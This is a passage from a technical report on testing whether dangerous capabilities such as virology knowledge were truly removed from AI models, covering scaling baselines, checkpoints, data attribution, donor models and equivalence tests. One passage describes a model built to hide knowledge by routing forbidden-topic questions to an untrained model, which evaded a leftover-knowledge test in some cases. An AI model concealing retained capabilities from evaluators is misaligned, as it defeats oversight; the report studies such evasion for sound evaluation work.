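| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

On non-viral proteins, the main filter changed the error by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. On viral proteins, both the filtered and unfiltered models improved, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the gap grew.

Both shortcuts fail on real data from the mutation task. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The gap between the smallest pair was about zero, and assuming the same gap at 3 billion parameters would have set the largest model's baseline 0.12 too high. Using the smallest filtered model's score as the baseline would have set it 0.07 too low.

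The rise in prediction error also varies widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, one family accounts for about 77.5 percent of the rise but fewer than a fifth of the viral test sequences. The rise is therefore roughly 0.7 nats for that family and 0.05 for the others. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so filtering had the most room to raise the error there. An evaluator whose test left it out would have measured less than a third of the average gap. Evaluators should therefore give the small and large models exactly the same test and report the gap for each topic separately.

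The last column shows that missing some of the forget data can matter more in larger models. Removing the non-viral lookalikes made almost no difference to the smallest models, so experiments at that size would have suggested leaving them in. At 3 billion parameters, removing them accounts for a third of the wider filter's total effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering, and the results for these protein models suggest that they do.

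### Predicting the largest pair from the smaller ones

The next table shows how well four rules extend the trend in prediction error under the main filter. Each rule first predicts the gap at 650 million parameters from the three smaller sizes, then the gap at 3 billion from the four smaller sizes. This is backdating with model size in place of time. With a straight line, the gap grows by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in size, and with a power curve, it grows by a fixed factor.

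| Rule | Predicted gap at 650 million | Predicted gap at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over the gap from the next size down | 0.074 | 0.125 |
| Straight line fitted to all smaller sizes | 0.101 | 0.161 |
| Straight line through the two nearest sizes | 0.129 | 0.178 |
| Power curve fitted to all smaller sizes | 0.250 | 0.459 |
| *Measured gap* | *0.125* | *0.173* |

The line through the two nearest sizes predicts the gap to within 0.005 nats at both 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The power curve predicts twice the true gap at 650 million and nearly three times the true gap at 3 billion. The error at 650 million was large enough that an evaluator could have ruled out the power curve before anyone trained the largest pair of models.

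These errors would change which models pass. With the power curve, a model would have to be about 0.46 nats worse than the original to match the baseline, so a perfect removal, which would make it only 0.173 nats worse, would fail. With the gap carried over from 650 million parameters, a model only 0.125 nats worse would pass, although it had kept more than a quarter of what the original learned from the viral proteins.

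The success of the best rule is encouraging but weak evidence. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so it is unclear how much of the match is luck. For the wider filter, the same rule predicts a total gap of 0.24 nats, and the measured gap was 0.26. As with the weights of a synthetic control, the evaluator should fix the rule in advance, using only the smaller sizes.

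The step from 650 million to 3 billion parameters is also short, less than a factor of five. A developer's model may be a thousand times larger than the largest pair. Extending the straight line through the last two protein models that far gives a gap of 0.39 nats, while a power curve through the same two points gives 0.75 nats. A test at small sizes may not distinguish the two fits well enough to show which to use for a thousandfold extrapolation.

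The gap depends on training length as well as model size. On a separate set of viral proteins, the gap at 650 million parameters rose from 0.038 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.107 after 150,000, and it was still growing. Stopping the small models' training early will therefore make the gap look too small. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while the two language-model studies used more data for larger models. A trend found with one method may not hold for the other, so the small pairs should be trained with the developer's own ratio of tokens to parameters.

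The same goes for later training. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest models on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, the filtered model also got better at ranking mutations in viral proteins. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same fine-tuning shrank the gap between them from 0.116 to 0.091. Measuring the gap only before fine-tuning would have overstated the difference between the finished models.

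The evaluator can also check the small models against the original model without retraining a full-size reference, by extending the trend in the small *unfiltered* models' scores to the original's size and comparing the prediction with its actual score. If the prediction is wrong, the small models are a poor guide to the large one, perhaps because the training recipes differ. An accurate prediction is some evidence that the unfiltered models' scores can be extrapolated, but it doesn't directly test whether the filtered models' scores can be.

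### Abilities that appear only at scale

A small model may be unable to do a task whether or not it was trained on the forget data. Both models in the pair then score no better than guessing, and the gap between them is zero. Rathi and Radford had this problem with medical exam questions. Their smaller unfiltered models were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect, so they used those questions only for their 1.8-billion-parameter models.

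The mutation task in the protein table follows the same pattern. Filtering had no detectable effect at 8 million or 35 million parameters, and a line through those two sizes predicts a drop of about 0.01 at 3 billion, where the measured drop was 0.124. A line through the 35-million and 150-million results does better, but still predicts a drop of only 0.036 at 650 million, where the measured drop was 0.068. A line through the 150-million and 650-million results predicts 0.119 at 3 billion, close to the measured 0.124. The extrapolation became reliable only once the smaller models could do the task reasonably well.

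Prediction error is a partial solution, because it changes before accuracy does. On two of the test sets Khaddaj and colleagues used, HellaSwag and COPA, small models did no better than guessing, but their errors still correlated strongly with the large models'. An evaluator can therefore extend the trend in error from small models to larger ones and convert the result into a score. But the conversion can introduce more mistakes, especially for whole tasks such as planning an experiment. A model might be only slightly worse at predicting the text of virology papers yet unable to plan an experiment, or much worse at predicting the text yet still able to plan one.

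A filter's effect can also reverse as models grow. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that filtering training data for educational web pages improved results on a test of whether one sentence follows from another at 240 million parameters, but worsened them at 1 billion. Accuracy on science questions rose at both sizes, by 2.1 points at the smaller and 2.5 at the larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that low-quality text hurts models trained with little computing power, but that large models with enough training close the gap. Both papers studied filters meant to improve a model rather than remove a capability, so they don't contradict the growing gaps described above, but they show that a filter's effect at one model size can be a misleading guide to its effect at another.

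Rathi and Radford warn that this could happen to removal as well. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter missed, or from a few documents found with a search tool. The filtering gap would then grow with model size up to some point and then shrink. An evaluator who extended the earlier trend would predict too large a gap, set the baseline too low and fail removals that had worked. None of the models in these studies has more than 5 billion parameters, so the studies can't show whether such a point exists.

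### How much retraining restores the capability

A relearning test needs its own baseline, which is the amount of further training a large retrained reference would need to regain the capability. Small pairs could also be used to estimate this amount, but the studies seem to disagree about how it changes with model size.

| Study | Training data for larger models | What happens as models grow |
|---|---|---|
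| Rathi and Radford | More | Recovery takes a smaller share of the original computing power |
| Roland and colleagues | More | A fixed sample of about 0.5 million tokens restores less |
| Maiwald and colleagues | The same amount | Recovery takes a larger share of the original tokens |

Maiwald and colleagues present their result as contrary to Rathi and Radford's. They had expected larger models to recover with fewer tokens, because larger models learn more from each token. The larger models improved faster, but they started so much further behind their unfiltered counterparts that they needed more tokens overall.

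Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure what recovery requires. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the computing power used for original training grew steeply with model size, so the computing power needed for recovery could rise in absolute terms while falling as a share of the original. In the protein experiment, every model was originally trained on the same number of tokens, so any rise in the tokens needed for recovery was also a rise in the share. Roland and colleagues' result fits a rise in the absolute amount needed, although they point out that a fixed sample is a shrinking fraction of a growing dataset.

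The protein evidence is also less clear for the largest model. Recovering the ability to predict viral proteins took about 0.1 percent of the original number of training tokens at 150 million parameters and about 0.3 percent at 650 million. At 3 billion, Maiwald and colleagues tested the model at only four points during retraining, so the figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.42 percent. The computing power needed certainly rose, because a larger model uses more for each token, but the number of tokens may have stopped rising.

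The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, cost $47 to $79 in chip time, not counting the work of collecting suitable data. A filtered model can therefore be a good reference for the influence claim and still offer little protection once someone has its parameters.

The absolute amount of training data needed to catch up also differs enormously between studies. The one-billion-parameter model that Glarou and Jaggi trained without medical documents caught up after 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, while the larger protein models needed around a billion tokens. Because the studies differ in subject, filter and kind of model, an evaluator can't reuse a published figure and has to measure the amount on pairs of small models built with the developer's own data and filter.

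A relearning test may nevertheless become more informative as models grow. Rathi and Radford also compared representation misdirection with filtering at each model size. As size increased, the unlearned models' resistance to retraining weakened faster than the filtered models' did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, and the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. If that trend continues, suppression will be easier to tell from removal in a large model than in the small ones that evaluators can afford to study.

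## Baselines estimated from checkpoints, data attribution and other models

A small retrained model differs from the original in size and often in other ways. The original model's checkpoints share its design, data and starting parameters, and developers usually save them anyway in case training fails.

### Comparing trends between checkpoints

A checkpoint from before the model trained on a text shows how well it predicted that text without having seen it. But the later model predicts most texts better, so a simple before-and-after comparison would also count improvements that came from other data. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, correct for this with difference-in-differences, the simpler relative of synthetic control. If Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to a group of texts, then

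effect = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

The model trained on the batch at step g. The subscript g − 1 marks the checkpoint just before that step, and c marks a later checkpoint. Y(g) is the average for the texts in the batch, and Y(∞) is the average for texts the model never trained on.

The invented figures below use prediction error, which is log-probability with the sign reversed.

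| Texts | Error before the batch | Error at the later checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| Never used in training | 3.02 | 2.80 | 0.22 |

Training on the batch lowered the error by 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 nats, so the baseline for the later checkpoint is 2.70 + 0.08 = 2.78 nats. Comparing only the two later errors would have overstated the effect as 0.10 nats, because the texts in the batch were slightly easier from the start.

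The estimate depends on two assumptions, parallel trends and no anticipation. Parallel trends means that without training on the batch, the model's error on it would have fallen by as much as its error on the unused texts. The batch and the unused texts don't have to be equally difficult, which helps when, for example, a developer has removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out texts. No anticipation means that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. This assumption is safe if the model sees each text once, but not if the "before" checkpoint comes from a second pass through the data.

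Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight public language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, the researchers treated all the texts between two checkpoints as one large batch. They measured 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data.

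Every large batch had an effect at the next checkpoint, but many of these effects were no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. The batches from just before the end had the strongest remaining effects. Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model, but less well from the two smallest models.

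For a batch from early in training, the estimated baseline is therefore often close to the original model's performance. This fits Speck and Shepard's finding that the effect of one passage had faded by the end of GPT-2's training. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast by retraining models that classify customers' banking questions. The median shift between original and retrained models was 0.035 on the benchmark's scale after deleting individual examples and 0.477 after deleting a whole class. For the one model with repeated training runs, the shift from deleting individual examples was no more than about twice the variation between those runs.

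### Why the method does not extend to virology

A developer's claim to have removed virology knowledge from a model covers the effects of thousands of training batches. If virology papers appear throughout training, the only checkpoint from before all of them is the randomly initialized model. Parallel trends from that checkpoint would mean that a model trained without virology improves as much on virology papers as on, say, history books, and there is no reason to expect that.

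Using held-out virology papers as the comparison group makes the trends more alike but introduces spillover, since training on some virology papers also improves predictions of others. Suppose training on a set of virology papers lowers the model's error by 0.50 nats on those papers and by 0.45 nats on held-out ones. The estimated effect is only 0.05 nats, which is what the model memorised about particular papers. The method has subtracted the general knowledge of virology that the developer claims to have removed.

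Adding up the effects of all the batches doesn't solve the problem either. If every batch repeats the same facts, leaving out any one batch changes little, but leaving out all of the batches removes the facts.

### When an earlier checkpoint can serve as the baseline

An earlier checkpoint can stand in for the retrained reference if it was saved before the model trained on any of the forget data and the model learned little else afterwards that would help on the test. Some developers add specialist data only near the end of training, so the checkpoint from just before that stage may qualify. Evaluators need a record of what the model trained on and when, and they must check that the earlier data contained no virology.

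The model usually learns other useful things after the checkpoint. The cleanest way to account for this is to continue training the checkpoint on the retain data alone, which produces a true retrained reference. If the forget data first appeared 90 percent of the way through training, this costs a tenth as much as a full run, or about $19 million instead of $190 million for the frontier model priced earlier.

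An easier remedy is to adjust the checkpoint's score for later progress. On the invented pathogen test, suppose a checkpoint saved before the model saw any virology scored 40, and the model's score on a general biology test rose by 6 points during the rest of training. The estimated baseline is 40 + 6 = 46, which is the true baseline in this example. If the evaluator had instead used a chemistry test on which the score rose by 10 points, the estimate would have been 50, which is 4 points too high. This is the difference-in-differences calculation with tests in place of texts. The evaluator has to justify the assumption of parallel trends for the chosen test before seeing the unlearned model's score.

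### Subtracting the forget data from the final model

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, use checkpoints in a different way. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, fine-tunes an earlier checkpoint on the forget data and treats the resulting change in its parameters as an estimate of what those data did to the final model. They then subtract that change from the final model:

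θ_unlearned = θ_final − α × (θ_1 − θ_0)

θ_0 stands for the checkpoint's parameters, θ_1 for its parameters after fine-tuning on the forget data, and α for how much of the change to subtract. A developer can also add back a similar change calculated from retain data. Simply going back to the checkpoint would lose everything the model learned afterwards.

The experiments used OLMo-2-7B, a public model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and three benchmarks described earlier: TOFU's invented authors, RESTOR's false claims about famous people, and the books from MUSE. For TOFU, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest in meaning to the reference's answer, the true answer or a wrong one. PrivLeak is negative when the forget data look too familiar and positive when they look too unfamiliar.

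| Model | TOFU: closest to the reference's answer (%) | RESTOR: accuracy (%) | Books: PrivLeak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 37.6 | −100 |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 31 | 45.7 | 56 |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion | 40 | 46.2 | 74 |
| Checkpoint at 3,691 billion | 44 | 47.3 | 28 |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion | 45 | 47.6 | 23 |
| Checkpoint just before the forget data | 42 | 47.8 | 15 |
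| Retrained reference | 99 | 49.8 | 0 |

The baseline estimate is good on RESTOR, where the nearest checkpoint comes within two points of the reference, but poor on the books, where even the nearest checkpoint is far outside MUSE's 5 percent tolerance. On TOFU, fewer than half of the answers match the reference's, but that figure is hard to judge because the 99 percent comes from comparing the reference with its own answers. Cho and colleagues found that retrained models with different seeds can disagree widely about individual answers, so a second reference might have scored well below 99 percent.

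The checkpoint has to come from before the model was trained on the forget data. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues trained a smaller model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. With a checkpoint from before TOFU, the unlearned model was statistically indistinguishable from the reference on TOFU's own test (p = 0.70), but with a later checkpoint from after TOFU, the test detected a clear difference (p ≈ 10⁻⁹).

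A developer also can't use an unlearning method's output as the baseline for testing that method, because the tested model and the baseline would match however much knowledge remained. *GUDA* (2026) uses unlearning in place of retraining for a different purpose, to estimate how much each group of training images contributed to an image generator's output. That is reasonable only if someone has already checked the unlearning against retraining.

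### Predicting the reference's outputs

Data attribution estimates how a model's outputs would change if some of its training data were missing. One approach is to fit a datamodel, a formula that predicts a model's output on one question from the list of examples in its training data:

1. Researchers train many models, each on a different random half of the data.
2. They record every model's output on the question.
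3. They use linear regression to give each training example i a weight β_i, which is the amount it adds to the output.

The estimated output without the forget data F is then

estimated baseline = original model's output − Σ_{i in F} β_i

Suppose an image classifier favours the right label for a photograph by a margin of 5.0, and the forget data are three pictures with weights of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.3. The weights sum to 1.7, so the estimated baseline margin is 5.0 − 1.7 = 3.3.

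*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) uses these predictions to solve a problem with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent raises a model's error on each forget example without any information about where to stop, so it raises the error too far on some examples and not far enough on others. If the retrained reference's outputs were available, a developer could instead train the original model to match them, which Georgiev and colleagues call oracle matching. In their tests, oracle matching took less than 5 percent of the computing power of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60 percent to do as well on the forget data.

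They then replaced the reference's real outputs with a datamodel's predictions. They tested this method on two sets of photographs, using forget sets of 10 to 1,000 pictures. Some forget sets were random, and others were groups of similar pictures, such as dogs facing the same way. They compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, picture by picture. Training on the predictions worked nearly as well as training on the real outputs and much better than earlier methods, several of which did worse than leaving the model unchanged.

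An evaluator needs only the predictions, because they already estimate the baseline. Even a perfect match with them would not prove that the capability was removed, as the bilingual model showed when it quickly relearned Korean.

The computing power required is a more serious obstacle. Georgiev and colleagues trained up to 20,000 models to fit their datamodels, though they found that 1,000 were enough. Training 1,000 models on half the data takes about as much computing power as retraining 500 reference models. They leave this training out of their comparison because one set of datamodels can serve many removal requests. Their less demanding alternative, TRAK, still used 300 model checkpoints, and they say that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much computing power as training the original model. An evaluator checking a single claim about virology could therefore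 retrain a reference model instead.

### Why attribution fails on large, related sets

A linear datamodel assumes that the effect of removing a group of documents is the sum of the effects of removing each one. This assumption is badly wrong when many documents repeat the same fact.

Suppose ten papers contain the answer to a question, and a model answers correctly if its training data include at least one of them. When researchers train models on random halves of the data, including a given paper changes the answer only if the other nine are all missing, which has a 1 in 512 chance. Each paper therefore gets a weight of about 1/512. The predicted drop in accuracy from removing all ten is the sum of these weights, about 2 percentage points, while the true drop is 100 points. The estimated baseline would be almost as high as the original model's score, so a model that still had all of the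 knowledge would pass.

Gunn (2026) generalizes this objection in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, arguing that an additive method's error becomes unreasonable once enough data are missing and that more computing can't reduce it. Additivity may work for random deletions but fail for deletions of many closely related examples, such as those about virology. Random deletions are also an easier test. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) points out that a retrained model can remain accurate on randomly deleted examples because the remaining data contain similar ones.

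Gunn's own method does not assume additivity, and it provably predicts outputs to any chosen accuracy if training responds smoothly enough to small changes in the data. The number of training runs it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so an error of 0.1 would require on the order of a hundred runs. The basic guarantee covers only a small, fixed number of deletions, and covering more requires a stronger assumption. Gunn has tested the smoothness assumption only on a tiny language model.

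Influence functions avoid training many models by using the slope and curvature of the finished model's error to estimate how its parameters would shift without a given example. Lesci and colleagues note that the standard justification requires training to have fully converged on an error surface with a single lowest point, and language models typically meet neither condition. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, show that a near-zero sum of the estimates for a group of examples may mean that no example mattered, or that large positive and negative effects cancelled out. In their experiments, the sum tended to be less accurate when effects varied more within a group. They improved the estimates by splitting each group into clusters and reweighting them, but only on small classifiers, and they didn't compare the results with ordinary retraining.

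The usual check on data attribution for language models is the linear datamodeling score, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes as testing whether attribution predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, ran this check on a language model with 50 million parameters. Averaged over five benchmarks, they report a rank correlation between predicted and actual results of 0.12 for TRAK, 0.17 for the best earlier method they tried, and 0.36 for their own method, which subtracts a penalty when the documents in a subset are similar. The improvement supports the objection to assuming that the effects of documents simply add up. However, a rank correlation of 0.36 is too weak to set a baseline, and even a perfect one would show only that the method puts the results in the right order, not that it predicts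 their size.

### Other developers' models

An outside evaluator may have neither the checkpoints nor the training data but can still test public models. A weighted average of those models' results would be a synthetic control in the ordinary sense.

Scores on common benchmarks have the structure that synthetic controls rely on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They found that three underlying factors explained about 97 percent of the variation, and the largest, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80 percent. In their notation,

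score of model m on test i ≈ γ_i · S_m

S_m is a short list of the model's abilities, and γ_i is how much the test depends on each. They correspond to the hidden traits μ and their importance λ in the econometric model. If a mixture of donors matches the original model on tests that depend on all three factors, it should also match on other tests that depend on those factors.

A removed capability is an exception to that pattern. A model trained without virology would have nearly the same general, reasoning and programming abilities as the original and differ mainly on virology, so three factors from general tests would not reveal the difference. If the donors were all trained on virology, the mixture predicts the score of a normally trained model with the same general ability, which is about 70 on the invented pathogen test instead of 46.

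The problem remains without a factor model. *Synthetic Control As Online Linear Regression* (2022) derives guarantees for synthetic controls without assuming a particular model of the outcomes. But these guarantees are only relative to alternatives such as other ways of weighting the donors, and if every donor has the same flaw, even the best weighting has it.

Kearns (2025) questions what the factors measure in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns analysed public models on 19 reasoning tasks using a standard factor analysis. One dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation and seemed to be largely a stand-in for model size. Two models can therefore match on this factor because they are the same size, even if they were trained on very different data.

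Kearns then built a model that explicitly accounts for size and used it to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. For each task, it learned from the weakest 80 percent of models and predicted the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the approach of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Errors on individual tasks ranged from 0.08 for reading facts about penguins from a table to 5.88 for ordering events in time, so an evaluator who needs a baseline for one test can't rely on the average.

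### Whether a usable donor pool exists

A donor must not have been trained on the forget data, directly or indirectly, and some donors should be at least as capable as the original model. Available models that meet one requirement tend to fall short on the other.

| Possible donor | Main problem | Likely error in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public model | It has probably trained on virology | Too high |
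| Model trained on the original's outputs | It may have learned virology from them | Too high |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | It is far smaller than a frontier model | Too low |
| Model trained only on text from before 1931 | It also lacks modern biology | Too low |

An ordinary public model learns mostly from web text, which includes some virology, so it has probably had the treatment. One such donor can be enough to spoil the estimate. In the earlier example, three untreated donors gave the correct baseline of 46. If the first donor had trained on virology and scored 58 instead of 42, the baseline would be

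0.5 × 58 + 0.3 × 48 + 0.2 × 53 = 54

With a tolerance of five points, an unlearned model that scored 58 would again pass.

Indirect exposure is harder to rule out. If the original model generated some of a donor's training text, its knowledge of virology may have spread to the donor even though the donor was never trained on a virology paper. Ruan and colleagues' sample already included models, such as Phi, that were trained on synthetic text. Only a donor's developer can say which models generated the synthetic text in its training data, and a developer who bought the text or collected it from the web may not know.

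Public scores can mislead in other ways. Kearns points out that some models have trained on the benchmark questions, and companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, or publish only their better results. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by running new, unpublished questions on every donor, but can't test models that companies never released.

The most capable models have no untreated donor near their level, and a weighted average of weaker models can't exceed the best of them. Extrapolation sometimes works. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was presumably trained on the same broad range of subjects as those models. Predicting how a frontier model would perform if it had not been trained on virology would require several untreated models of different sizes, which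 the evaluator would probably have to train.

An outsider who can test the unlearned model but not the original can still make limited use of treated donors. If the unlearned model scores as well on pathogen tests as ordinary public models of the same general ability, the developer's claim is doubtful. If it scores worse, the outsider learns only that something lowered the score.

Two keyword searches of preprints found no study that applies synthetic controls to capability removal, but such a limited search could easily have missed one. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses the method to estimate how much ChatGPT's release changed the words people use in speech. The treated units are words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, and the donors are words whose use had followed a similar path before the release. The study's most demanding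 assumption is that the release didn't affect the donor words, since ChatGPT may have shifted the whole language. The researchers couldn't guarantee this, so they chose donors that seemed unlikely to be affected. An evaluator choosing donor models has the same problem and far fewer candidates to choose from.

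## Placebo tests and the verdict, with a worked example

A developer who has removed a capability hopes to show that the unlearned model does not differ from its baseline, whereas an economist who builds a synthetic control is usually looking for an effect, such as the cost of German reunification. Ordinary significance tests don't suit the developer's claim well, because they can provide evidence of a difference but not of its absence. A null result could mean that the models match or that the test was too small to detect the difference.

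### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

On the invented pathogen test, the original model scored 70 and the retrained reference scored 46. Suppose an unlearned model scores 57, so it has kept 11 of the 24 points that the forget data added. With 100 questions, the 11-point difference between the unlearned model and the reference has a standard error of about 7 points and a p-value of 0.12. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so an evaluator who passes any model without a significant difference would approve one with nearly half the capability left. With 1,000 questions, the same two scores would give a p-value below one in a million.

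This mistake is built into a common unlearning metric. Maini and colleagues treat a high p-value on TOFU as strong forgetting, and *DP2Unlearning* (2025) counts any value of 0.05 or more as good forgetting. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), every method scored worse when the forget set grew fivefold. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, found that the p-value did not change steadily as the two models' results moved apart, and replaced it with a measure of the distance between those results.

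### Reversing the burden of proof

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the models differ by a meaningful amount, and the evaluator needs data to reject it. The evaluator first chooses a margin M, the largest difference that is too small to matter. If g is the unlearned model's score minus the baseline, and SE is the standard error of that gap, both of these must hold:

(g + M) ÷ SE ≥ t

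(g − M) ÷ SE ≤ −t

For large samples and the usual 5 percent error rate, t is 1.645. The first condition rules out a model too far below the baseline, and the second rules out one too far above it. Both hold exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval, g ± t × SE, lies between −M and M. Drug regulators use the same rule for generic medicines, requiring the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the generic's measurements to the original drug's to fall between 0.80 and 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

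The interval leads to one of three verdicts.

| 90 percent interval for the gap | Verdict | Example with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely inside the margin | Pass | −1 to 4 |
| Entirely outside the margin | Fail | 8 to 14 |
| Crosses an edge of the margin | Cannot tell | −1 to 23 |

The last example is the model that scored 57. An interval of 1 to 4 would pass even though it excludes zero, because the difference is real but too small to matter.

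Reversing the assumption also means that a small sample makes the test harder to pass. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) describes the opposite problem in economics, where analysts with small samples can "pass" a check of parallel trends just by finding too little evidence against them. With 100 questions, even two identical scores of 46 give an interval of about −12 to 12 for the difference between them, so no model could pass with a margin of 5. The sample sizes in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) imply that each model would have to answer about 1,700 questions for a perfect removal to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Asking both models the same questions lowers that number, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

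Lakens also describes a version that checks only the upper limit. This version suits the claim that a model is no more capable than the baseline, but the influence claim requires checking both limits.

### How wide the margin should be

Replication noise sets the lower limit for the margin. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) shows that too strict a test rejects correctly retrained models. In an experiment with a small image classifier and ten pictures to forget, the researchers compared a retrained reference with two other models retrained on the same data, one with a different batch size and one with half as many training steps. When the standard was an exact match, three of the four statistical tests rejected both models every time. With a small tolerance (ε = 0.1), the fourth test still rejected the model with fewer steps every time and the one with a different batch size 40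 percent of the time, but it rejected two rough unlearning methods only 10 percent of the time.

They solve this by asking whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained one or to the original. Both retrained models passed this test, and three of the four unlearning methods failed. But a model can pass after moving only slightly more than halfway from the original to the reference. The unlearned model that scored 57 would pass, because it is 11 points from the reference and 13 from the original. The test can show that a removal failed badly, but an evaluator still needs a margin to show that one succeeded.

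The margin also has an upper limit, which depends on how much leftover capability would be harmful, and statistics can't determine that amount. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a theory to guide them use the smallest effect their budget allows them to detect. This is bad advice for a dangerous capability, because a developer who ran a smaller evaluation would get a more generous margin. Yang and Yeung's results show the same risk, since most of the models that passed belonged to the family with the noisiest references. If replication noise is larger than the largest harmless difference, no margin is acceptable, and the verdict is "cannot tell" until someone finds a more precise test.

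### Placebo tests for a removal claim

A sound margin is no help if the baseline is wrong. Placebo tests can check both the baseline and the removal test itself.

For a placebo test, the evaluator leaves one unaffected benchmark, such as a law exam, out of the matching, calculates the donor weights from the others, and uses them to predict the original model's score on the omitted benchmark. The true effect there is zero, so any gap between the predicted and actual scores is the stand-in's error. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) does the same with backdating, and compares the interval for the error with thresholds chosen beforehand.

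With several benchmarks, the evaluator has to combine the gaps. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) considers the largest gap, the average gap, and the root mean square. The largest gap is the strictest choice. The average is safe only if all the gaps have the same sign, since errors of +6 on law and −6 on programming would average to zero. The evaluator can then measure collateral damage by repeating the comparison with the unlearned model. If the donors predict the original model's law score well but the unlearned model scores far lower, the unlearning probably damaged its knowledge of law.

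An evaluator can compare the forget facts with facts the model was never taught, as Yang and Yeung did. To check this comparison for false alarms, the evaluator can split the never-taught facts at random and treat one part as the forget facts. Over many such splits, a test with a threshold of 0.05 should indicate leftover knowledge no more than about 5 percent of the time.

The evaluator should try the removal test on models whose status is known. The original model must fail and a retrained reference must pass. When no full-size reference exists, the evaluator can use a small one, or treat each filtered donor in turn as the unlearned model. The evaluator should also include models built to hide knowledge. Yang and Yeung tested one that sent every question about a forgotten subject to the untrained starting model and all other questions to the original, and their test for leftover knowledge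 missed it in 10 of 45 cases.

It takes many known models to show that false passes are rare. If none of n models that still have the knowledge passes the test, the 95 percent upper limit on the false-pass rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three models, the limit is 63 percent. With the 30 that Dorna and colleagues trained on the target facts, it would be about 10 percent. The formula assumes that the models are independent, which isn't true of models that share a design or training data. Yang and Yeung calculated a similar limit for their selection method and got 6.4 percent when they treated 45 cases as independent, but 28.3 percent when they grouped the cases into nine model designs.

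The models without the knowledge also need careful design. Dorna and colleagues trained theirs on altered or alternative data with a similar structure, so that a metric could not separate the two groups by familiarity with the format alone. *Open-MMUnlearning* then picks the score threshold that sorts the most models correctly, which treats a false pass and a false failure as equally bad. For a dangerous capability, an evaluator would probably want a stricter threshold that almost no model with the knowledge could pass. The evaluator should check that threshold on models that were not used to choose it.

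### The smallest p-value a test can give

Some tests involve too few models or too few facts to detect leftover knowledge, however much there is. The evaluator can work this out before running the test.

The placebo test across donors ranks the unlearned model and its J donors by error ratio (forget-domain error divided by fit error). If the unlearned model is no different from the donors, its chance of coming first is

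1 ÷ (J + 1)

With N donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 donors. Lei and Sudijono note that researchers often drop donors with a poor placebo fit. Dropping even one of 19 raises the minimum to 1/19, or about 0.053, so the test can no longer reach 0.05.

Lei and Sudijono also warn about two ways around the limit. A researcher can leave the treated unit out of its own ranking, which makes a p-value of zero possible but raises the false-alarm rate above the stated level. Or the researcher can subtract a random amount from the p-value, which is valid in theory but lets anyone repeat the random draw until they get the result they want.

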